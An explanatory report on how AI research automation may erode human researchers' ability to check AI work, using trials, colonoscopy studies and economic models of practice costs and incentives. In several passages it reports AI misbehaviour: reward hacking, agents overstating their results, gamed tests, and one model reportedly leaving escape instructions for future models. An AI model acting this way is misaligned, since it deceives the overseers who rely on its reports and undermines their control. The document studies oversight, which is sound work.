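# Mandates and incentives for keeping human AI researchers in practice when practice slows research

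## Which skills are at stake, and why does practising them slow research?

For most of the field's history, people did every step of AI research themselves. Since about 2025, the few companies that lead the field, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have handed a growing share of the work to their own models. This is called AI research automation, and it can cover part or all of the work, from writing code to choosing experiments. The people who remain mostly direct the systems and check their output. Checking takes skill, and people keep a skill by using it. But a researcher who spends an afternoon working without AI to stay in practice gets less done than a colleague who uses it.

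### How people do AI research, and what AI now does of it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a training technique that might help or a possible cause of some odd behaviour, and decide which deserve time. They then design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and putting data together. Next they run the experiments, which at the largest scale is a job in itself because a training run spreads over many machines and someone has to notice when it starts to go wrong. Finally, they analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. Throughout, someone other than the author reviews each code change for mistakes before it enters the shared codebase.

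Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

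A March 2026 poll of 130 staff on Anthropic's research teams gave a lower figure. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the truth was somewhat lower, partly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, with engineers approving it.

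In research, Claude is already better than skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

It is less clear whether people or models are better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whose next step was better. The judge preferred the best model's step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that, for now, people have the advantage in judging which problems matter,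 which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Newer figures point to further delegation. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by the company's own measure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did.

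The skills at stake therefore include some that researchers now seldom use, such as writing code, tracing bugs and keeping an experiment running by hand. They also include judgement, which researchers use every day. The worry is that judgement depends partly on the hands-on skills. One Anthropic employee quoted in the June article had not written code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

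### Why practice costs research time

Unaided practice means doing real or realistic research work without AI help to keep a skill. For example, an engineer might switch off the AI agents and track down the cause of a failed training run. The practice share is the fraction of a researcher's working time spent on unaided practice, so half a day in a five-day week is a practice share of 10%.

Part of the slowdown is lower output per hour. If the median estimate in Anthropic's poll were right, an hour without AI would yield a quarter of what an hour with AI yields. That estimate is probably too high, which would make the real loss smaller, but people who work with these tools don't think it is zero. Singh and colleagues build the trade-off into an economic model of a firm and a worker whose unaided output falls short of what the AI delivers when it works. Every task the firm routes through the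 worker lowers output today but preserves human ability as a fallback for when the AI fails, errs or cannot be trusted.

The other part is attention, and it may well be larger. Anthropic reported in June that as staff across the company pushed more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. It cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project still goes only five times faster. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An engineer who leaves the review queue for an afternoon therefore gives up the code she would have directed in that time and may also delay finished work from several agents. An hour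 away holds up more work when each person supervises more agents.

Companies can reduce these delays by having agents work through a backlog while their supervisor is busy, and by having AI take over some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. With shorter queues, a human reviewer's absence causes less delay, but the reviewer also gets less practice at reviewing.

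Chan and colleagues point out that automating routine coding and experiments could give researchers more time for oversight, but that researchers may instead spend that time making AI more capable.

### Skill decay and the paradox of supervision

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use, as when someone tries to speak a school language after twenty years. Automation makes the problem worse. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more reliable a system is, the less able its operators become to step in when it fails.

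In AI research the same difficulty appears as a paradox of supervision, in which checking AI work requires skills that decay when researchers rely on AI. Anthropic's staff raised this worry in a 2025 company survey. When a researcher delegates her coding to an AI, the code mostly works, so she runs into fewer errors. Working through errors was how she learned where such code tends to break. Some months later, the AI makes a subtle mistake in the design of an experiment. She is the last check on it, but she is now less likely to notice it. Her output with AI has looked better than ever, so neither she nor her manager has had reason to notice a decline in her skills.

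Chan and colleagues make a similar point about oversight, by which they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to spot errors.

Not every lost skill matters. Few programmers today can write assembly, the low-level code that processors run, and hardly anyone wants them to practise it, because compilers translate higher-level languages into machine instructions. Chan and colleagues compare how AI might improve oversight to how higher-level languages let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. If AI agents were as dependable as compilers, skill decay among researchers would be ordinary technical progress.

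AI agents are not yet as dependable as compilers, whose bugs are rare. An agent can misunderstand what its user wants. It can also reward hack, which means meeting the literal requirements of a test without doing the task. How long people need to keep the skill depends on how long this difference in dependability lasts.

Which skills researchers keep also matters. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, divide coding into four skills and ask which of them help a person oversee AI-written code. Debugging helps because it lets people see that code is wrong and why. Reading code and understanding the concepts behind it also help, but remembering exact syntax matters less and less. Typing familiar code from memory would take as much time from research as any other practice, yet maintain the least useful of the four skills.

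### Never acquiring a skill: the programming trial

Shen and Tamkin also ran a randomised trial as part of an Anthropic research programme. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could produce the full correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

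The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was fairly large (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010). The gap was widest on debugging questions, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to programmers without AI hitting more errors and having to resolve them alone.

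How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns:

| What participants did with the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug and verify repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
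| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and self-selected, so the table cannot prove that asking conceptual questions protects learning. It does suggest that banning AI is not the only way to keep people thinking, which would affect how much any practice scheme slows research.

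In this trial, working without AI barely slowed participants. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The gap was small partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. That result will not carry over to a company where agents do hours of work from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with agents too, because the user no longer has to think out each question. Since the trial, the time lost by practising without AI and the need for that practice have probably both grown.

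Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies had a compliance problem that is relevant to any rule about unaided work. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. With stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers got compliance only after they moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

None of the participants knew Trio before this trial, so those using AI failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the atrophy of an ability a person once had, and describes it as the easier problem to fix, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. The paper also treats the decline as detectable because the person now does worse on assessments they once passed, though this is true only if somebody tested them earlier.

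Someone who never learned a skill has nothing to maintain through practice and needs training instead. This distinction matters for the supply of future reviewers. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. The juniors who do join learn the work alongside agents.

More than half of each group in Shen and Tamkin's study reported at least seven years of coding, although Anthropic's summary calls the participants "mostly junior". At every level of experience, the programmers without AI scored higher on average. Experienced people, too, seem to learn less about a new tool when AI does the work, which matters in AI research because the tools change constantly.

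### Losing a skill: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence on professionals losing an ability they already had comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to flag suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then had the tool for only some examinations, depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors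 had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study for the American College of Gastroenterology.

The study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI. Zhou notes that the patients differed somewhat between the periods, that the paper does not fully explain how they were selected, and that it omits how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect detection considerably. The effect remained after adjusting for patient age, sex and other factors, but other changes between the periods could still explain it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI.

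A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them got worse and three got better. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest decline remains possible. A decline as steep as the central Polish estimate (0.69) looks unlikely, though the two studies used different measures.

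Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary, fading once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

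AI researchers look more like the Polish doctors on both counts, because their access to AI does not end with a study phase and they report benefiting a great deal from it. If the loss of skill does fade quickly, fairly short spells without AI might be enough to undo it, though no one has tested this on researchers.

Very long exposure may be worse. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, on accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade. After they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

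No comparable evidence exists for expert AI researchers. Shen and Tamkin tested people on one unfamiliar library, minutes after they first used it. The colonoscopy studies concern a visual task that doctors repeat many times a week and whose results are easy to count. AI researchers less often have to decide whether an experimental result is real or whether an agent has quietly cheated on a test, and those judgements are much harder to score. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, reports that even for ordinary software engineers, the evidence of skill loss consists of industry usage data and self-reports.

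The claim that researchers lose the ability to check AI work is an inference from a plausible mechanism and from neighbouring professions. It is most convincing for debugging and hands-on diagnosis, which some researchers have almost stopped doing. It is weaker for judging which results to trust, because researchers still do this daily, though with less and less first-hand experience to draw on.

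## What would practice cost a company, and what would it buy?

Researchers may be losing the ability to check AI work, though the evidence is indirect. A company that wants to guard against this has to give up some research time. A simple model, in which every number is an assumption, gives a rough idea of how much. It compares two companies that start out equal and work in the same way, except that researchers at one set aside time for unaided practice.

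### How far behind a company would fall

Research moves in cycles, with the result of one experiment shaping the choice of the next. The effect of practice on the length of a cycle depends on:

- h, the share of the cycle during which the work waits on people. For the rest it waits on something else, usually computing power.
- p, the practice share.
- u, the factor by which AI multiplies what a person gets done in an hour.

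If an hour of unaided practice yields one unit of work, an hour with AI yields u units. A researcher who practises for a share p of her time therefore produces (1 − p)u + p, while a colleague who never practises produces u. Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − p(1 − 1/u). The human part of the cycle stretches in inverse proportion and the rest takes as long as before, so the whole cycle lengthens by the factor

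(1 − h) + h / (1 − p(1 − 1/u)).

With a practice share of 10%, or half a day a week, and u at 4 (the median estimate in Anthropic's staff poll), a researcher gets through 92.5% as much work, and the human part of the cycle takes 8.1% longer. If people limit half the cycle (h = 0.5), the whole cycle takes 4.1% longer. In a year the company completes what its rival completed in about 351 days, which leaves it 14 days behind. The gap is 3 days if h is 0.1 and 25 days if h is 0.9. Over two years on the same terms, the gap would double.

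Other estimates of u run from about 1.5 to 12. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, casts doubt on the fourfold figure and gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55. Technical staff surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had roughly doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain in research output at the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write wordier code or code of little value.

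The highest and most recent figure is from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold. Cotra had separately estimated that it would take roughly a tenfold speed-up of researchers to explain how fast Anthropic's models have been improving.

These are mostly people's impressions of their own work, and METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report, noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a measured comparison. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight with Opus 4.6. The pilot compares one AI with another,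 so it can't give a value for u, but it suggests that u rises from one generation of models to the next.

Fortunately, the answer depends less on u than one might expect. The table gives the days a company loses in a year at a practice share of 10%:

| Assumed value of u | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 2 | 11 | 20 |
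| 4 (median in Anthropic's poll) | 3 | 14 | 25 |
| 12 (informal reports that Cotra cites) | 4 | 18 | 30 |
| Practice yields no usable work at all | 4 | 19 | 33 |

The bottom row shows the most time practice can take from research, because an hour of practice can't take more than an hour. Once AI does most of the work, improving it further barely increases the time lost.

The number of days is almost proportional to the share of time spent on practice. At 2%, which is less than an hour a week, the middle case falls from 14 days to about 3.

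The model leaves out some factors that could raise or lower the result. A reviewer who is away for an afternoon may hold up finished work from several agents, which would slow research more than the formula implies. But people who keep their skills may direct agents better during the rest of the week and recover some of the lost time.

### When computing power sets the pace

Suppose an experiment occupies a company's chips for nine days, and its researchers then need one day to interpret it and set up the next. Practice that lengthens the researchers' work by 8% adds about two hours to the ten-day cycle, or nothing if they practise while the experiment runs. Now suppose the experiment takes one day and the researchers need nine. The same practice adds more than 17 hours, during which the chips sit idle.

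Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the views of five researchers from leading AI companies on a scenario in which each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. They thought that computing power for experiments would probably become the bottleneck. That suggests h is low once thinking is abundant, but it leaves open how high h is while people still have to approve the work.

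The statistical evidence is no clearer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates two models of AI research and gets opposite answers. In the first, computing power and thinking can largely replace each other, so a company could make up for lost researcher time by buying more chips. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and finds that neither can replace the other, so whichever is scarcer limits how fast research can go.

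Redwood Research takes a middle position, treating research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means how fast the staff effectively work and compute means computing power for experiments. Under this model, a 7.5% drop in labour slows progress by 4.2%, or 15 days a year, close to the 14 days the delay formula gives in the middle case. Redwood Research considers exponents on labour between 0.3 and 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which gives a range of 8 to 19 days. It also attributes about a third of overall AI progress to larger training runs, which practice wouldn't slow, so the central estimate of the loss in overall progress falls to about 10 days.

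The value of h will change over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit. So h could well rise while people still choose the experiments and approve the results. Companies may also raise it by buying chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to expand computing power in proportion, because each limits how useful the other can be.

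If AI eventually runs the whole process, Anthropic expects the availability of computing power to determine the pace. Then h would fall to nearly zero, and practice would barely slow research. So practice may slow research most shortly before AI reaches that point.

A company could estimate its h from its records by comparing how long finished experiments wait for someone to look at them with how long people wait for experiments to finish. Outsiders have much less information. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, and those figures would help estimate h.

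### What the lost days buy

Practice resembles insurance, in that a company pays every year for something that helps only in a bad one. It pays off if

Keeping researchers in practice is worth the cost to a company when (chance of a serious error that AI checks miss) × (added chance that a practised person catches it) × (loss if nobody does) > cost of practice.

Suppose a day of research progress is worth $20 million to the company. The 14 days lost in the middle case then cost $280 million a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance of a serious error getting past the AI checks, and that practice raises the chance of a person catching it by 10 percentage points, say from 30% to 40%. Practice would then change the outcome in one year out of 500. To justify $280 million a year, the error would have to cause a loss of more than $140 billion. If practice takes 3 days, the threshold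 is $30 billion, and if it takes 25 days, it is $250 billion.

An ordinary research failure, such as a ruined training run, might waste $500 million, far less than a loss of $140 billion. Even with a one-in-five chance of such a failure each year and the same 10-point gain, practice would save only $10 million a year on average. Preventing everyday mistakes adds something to the case for practice, but on these numbers most of the benefit has to come from preventing a catastrophe.

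Nobody has good data on either probability, and the threshold is very sensitive to both. It drops to $14 billion with a 10% chance of a serious error and a 20-point gain from practice, and rises above $1 trillion with a 0.5% chance and a 5-point gain. The closest evidence on the gain from practice is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which the detection rate fell by 6 points. Using 6 points instead of 10 would put the threshold at about $233 billion, though finding growths on a screen is a poor proxy for finding a flaw in an experiment.

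The value of a day is also uncertain, and it may be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. A lag of 14 days would therefore mean a larger gap in ability than it used to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Faster progress also raises the potential loss because a single decision, such as whether to develop the next model, could then lead to a bigger jump in capability, as Chan and colleagues observe.

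A company has more control over how many people practise. If a tenth of its researchers spend 10% of their time on it, practice slows research by less than a day and a half a year in the middle case, and the threshold falls to about $14 billion, provided those researchers are the ones who would see the error. That is far better than having everyone practise, but it looks less good if everyone else is waiting for those same researchers to review their work.

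Researchers who practise also need enough time to review the AI's work. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity to oversee AI research from the oversight that actually happens, because a company may leave that capacity unused to save money or time. A skilled reviewer with three minutes for each change may catch no more problems than an unskilled one, and the 10-point gain would then be zero.

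### Why the company's answer can differ from society's

Suppose an error would do $1 trillion of damage, mostly to people outside the company, and that the company itself stands to lose at most $100 billion. With the same probabilities as before, practice is worth $200 million a year to the company, which is less than the $280 million it costs. To everyone taken together it is worth $2 billion. The company would be right, by its own accounts, to turn down something worth seven times its price. (How much of the damage the law can make a company pay for is a separate problem.)

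The cost also looks different from outside the company, because much of what the company loses in those 14 days is position relative to its rivals. If a customer buys from a competitor that released its model first, the company loses the sale, but the customer still has a model to use. If every company practised equally, none would lose its place, and the public would get new models slightly later.

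People disagree about whether that delay would be harmful. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, warn against slowing AI lightly, because more advanced systems could bring economic growth and new cures. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. By his reasoning, a small delay shared by all companies might be a benefit.

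Some errors, such as an outage that drives customers to a rival, may instead harm the company a great deal and society very little. A company looking after its own interests might therefore keep its engineers good at restoring a failed service, but not at noticing that a training method has made a model slightly less honest.

### Will the skills be obsolete before the insurance pays?

If AI will soon check AI research better than any person can, both probabilities in the condition shrink towards zero, and the days a company spends on practice are wasted. The people running the leading companies expect rapid automation. Fist and colleagues cite statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI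 in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027.

The objection is strongest for hands-on troubleshooting, which is also the skill with the clearest evidence of disuse. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the system, and in about two hours Claude found the single debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

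Automated code review offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of the bugs behind those incidents, so the figure shows that the AI catches some bugs people miss, but not that people are better at catching the other two-thirds. Comparing the two would also require knowing how many of the bugs that people catch would get past the AI.

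If a better AI reviewer caught a third of the serious errors that now go undetected, though, the annual chance in the worked example would fall from 2% to 1.3%, and the threshold would rise from $140 billion to $210 billion. That would weaken the case for practice but not end it. Practice would be worth only a tenth as much if the AI caught nine in ten of the errors that its predecessors missed.

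Machine-checked proofs can go further. An AI writes a proof that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a small, well-tested piece of software verifies every step. Nobody needs the skill to find mistakes in the proof, but someone still has to understand the statement it proves, because a correct proof of the wrong property offers no protection. Many questions in AI research have no such statement, because it is hard to express in a formal language that a model is honest or that an experiment tested what its designers meant it to test.

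Anthropic's comparison of next steps is the most direct evidence on research judgement, and it supports both sides. Where the researcher had taken a detour, the judging model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's step better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. That is quick improvement in a skill people regard as their own. But where the researcher's move was already strong, the judging model rated the AI's step better only about 20% of the time.

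A rough calculation from the two figures suggests that always following the model would beat the researcher more often than not only if researchers went astray at more than about two-thirds of such moments. We can't tell from Anthropic's samples how often they do, because the company chose each moment according to whether the researcher had gone astray. In practice nobody labels the moments in advance, so a researcher needs judgement to tell when her own plan is weak. If she can, she benefits from the model's suggestions without throwing away her good ideas.

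The replies to the objection are strongest where no mechanical check exists. In an Anthropic project on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed about 23% of a measured performance gap in a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and someone still had to check whether the result held outside the test. It did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

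Agents did worse on a less structured task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains. The paper's short answer to its title is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is a warning to any reviewer who relies on an agent's account of its work. In OpenAI's figures, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fist and colleagues raise the possibility that gains on work with checkable answers will not carry over to work without them.

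AI checks may also fail at the same time as the systems they check. If the same company trained the model that wrote a change and the model that reviews it, both may have the same blind spot. Deliberate misbehaviour would be worse. Fist and colleagues mention reports that an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking ability, left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment. A high average catch rate for ordinary bugs gives little assurance against that kind of behaviour.

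Practice this year mainly protects this year's research, and the company can stop it as soon as the skill loses its value. A forecast of full automation in 2028 is therefore a poor reason to give up practice in 2026, though it is a better reason not to begin a five-year programme that trains newcomers from scratch. The colonoscopy research, however, hints that lost skill may return quickly once people work without AI again. If that holds for researchers, a company could let skills lapse and restore them when necessary, provided it learns of trouble a few weeks ahead.

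Which skills researchers should keep practicing depends on how far one expects automated checking to spread. Someone who thinks it will soon cover nearly everything should drop routine debugging and infrastructure repair first, then line-by-line code review, and keep only the practice of judging what the checks test. Someone who expects AI to stay unreliable wherever answers are hard to score would keep much more, including designing experiments without help and tracing strange results back through the code and data, which is how a researcher finds out that an agent has gamed a test.

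Both would pay for people who can read a specification or a scoring rule and see how a system could satisfy it without doing the job. Practicing this skill also takes relatively little time. In an afternoon, a researcher can work out by hand whether a finished experiment's result is real and compare her verdict with the AI reviewer's. She may also find an error that the reviewer missed.

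## Would a company racing its rivals pay for practice unprompted?

In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders already saw their staff losing skills, and more than 60% expected skill loss to become a real threat within three to five years. So a lack of warning is probably not the main obstacle to practice. In several economic models, an employer can foresee the loss, count its cost correctly and still decide to accept it.

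### A manager who sees the decay coming

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a single worker whose employer decides what share of her work, x, she does with AI. Her skill, S, is the amount she can produce without it. At any moment she produces

(1 − x)S + (α + βS − γx)x.

The first part is her unaided work. In the second part, α is what the AI adds no matter who uses it, and β measures how much its value depends on her skill. The γ term is there because people delegate the easiest tasks first, so each further task gains less. Her skill changes at the rate

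κ((1 − x)S̄ − S),

where S̄ is the most skill she could have and κ is the speed at which people learn and forget. If x stays the same, her skill drifts towards (1 − x)S̄. Someone who does half her work with AI ends up with half of her potential skill. Unaided work is the only practice in this model, so 1 − x is in effect the practice share.

The employer chooses x to maximise output over time, giving later output less weight. Suppose it discounts the future at 10% a year, S̄, γ and α are all 1, κ is 0.3, and the AI helps everyone equally (β = 1). Its best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output rises 11% at once, then declines as skill fades, falling below its old level after about seven years and settling 1.6% below it. The employer has still chosen correctly by its own reckoning, because the gains come first and count for more. With the other values unchanged, the same pattern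 holds for any α between 0.75 and 1.25.

A shorter horizon makes the loss bigger. In Caosun and Aral's example, where the AI's value depends more on skill (β = 1.3), a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI for 26% of her work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Her skill settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's policy and 86% under her own. An employer that looks only two years ahead, as a company might if it expected the race to be over by then, would use AI for 31% of the work in the simpler example above, and output would end up nearly 10% below where it started.

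These gains are far smaller than the ones AI companies report. Suppose that a fully skilled researcher who uses AI for everything produces four times what she could alone, the median estimate in Anthropic's staff poll. If in the model that gain comes from the AI itself (α = 4, β = 1), the best policy is to use AI for everything, even though her skill falls to nothing and output settles at three times its old level. If the gain comes through her judgement (α = 1, β = 4), using AI for everything eventually drives output to zero, and the best constant level of AI use in the long run is only three-eighths of the work.

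AI companies presumably fall between the two, closer to the first when writing code and closer to the second when deciding which results to trust. But α rises with each generation of models, and Caosun and Aral acknowledge that this can push an employer towards full automation.

The model fits these companies in one respect, which is that the people who set the pace of work answer for the next release, while the harm from lost skill comes later. Its largest omission is the possibility of serious failure, since a less skilled worker in the model only produces less. The model also assumes that using AI always erodes skill, so it leaves out what researchers learn by directing agents. Lost skill returns slowly in the model, with a half-life of 2.3 years when κ is 0.3, but that value of κ is an assumption, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results hint that real recovery could be much faster.

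When AI mostly replaces skill (β well below 1), the model can predict that a workforce will split into two groups. In one example, workers who start with more than about a third of their potential skill develop it fully and use little or no AI, while those who start with less come to depend on AI and lose all their skill. The threshold is higher when the manager is more impatient. The prediction that experienced workers will use little AI looks wrong for AI companies, where senior people also rely on it. The prediction for juniors is more worrying, because companies will need some of them as future reviewers.

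### Leaving it to the researchers

A company could let its researchers decide how much to practice, since they keep their skills when they change jobs. Caosun and Aral find that workers who value skill for reasons beyond their current employer's output use AI less. They compare an engineer in a city with many employers, who can use her coding skills to get another job, with one in a company town, who has less reason to protect hers.

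Researchers also have to resist the temptation of immediate rewards. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, an MIT working paper, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) study a junior researcher who chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. She can do either herself or hand it to an AI. While she is inexperienced, the AI is more likely to succeed than she is, but she learns only by doing the work. Passing up an immediate reward takes self-control, and the effort required grows with the square of that reward.

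Suppose a researcher would succeed at a short project 30% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, and that success is worth 1. Her long project, which she does without AI, yields nothing today. The difficulty of sticking to it is proportional to the square of the expected value she passes up by not doing the short one. Before AI arrives, she passes up 0.3, which squares to 0.09. Once AI is available, she passes up 0.8, which squares to 0.64, so the long project is about seven times as hard to stick to.

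A researcher's response to AI depends on her patience and on how hard she finds self-control. An impatient researcher hands the work to AI. She may have it do the long project, which gets the project done but teaches her nothing (Fudenberg and Levine call this "blowing off"), or she may drop the long project for quick AI-assisted ones ("discouragement"). A patient researcher may keep working without AI but still switch to the quick project, because the long one now takes too much self-control. AI can also lead someone to acquire skill she would otherwise have done without, because it makes staying unskilled less attractive, but she is worse off than if AI had never arrived.

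The model describes newcomers better than established researchers. In it, skilled people never use AI because they do better alone, which is plainly not true at the leading companies. Still, the temptation to use AI instead of practicing seems real at any level of experience. An engineer who has set aside an afternoon to trace a fault by hand knows that an agent could probably find it in a few minutes. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people off AI even in a short trial, where much less was at stake.

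Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, go further and assume that people ignore AI's effect on their own future skill, which they say matches how individuals use it. As the AI improves, people then put in less effort, which leaves them less skilled, and long-run output can fall. If researchers behave this way, they won't keep up their own practice when an impatient manager neglects it.

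### Paying for skills that rivals can hire

A general skill is worth as much to other employers as to the one that paid to build or maintain it. Many of the skills that practice protects are general. For example, someone who can work out why a training run failed at one AI company can do the same at another.

Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) explains why a firm in a competitive labour market won't pay for general skill. If practice makes a researcher worth $100,000 a year more to any AI company, rivals will bid her pay up by $100,000, and her employer will have to match them or lose her. Either way, an employer that paid for the practice earns nothing from it. The employer will therefore offer practice only if she bears the cost by accepting lower pay while she practises. In the earlier middle case, with half a day of practice a week, she would give up pay equal to 7.5% of what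 she produces.

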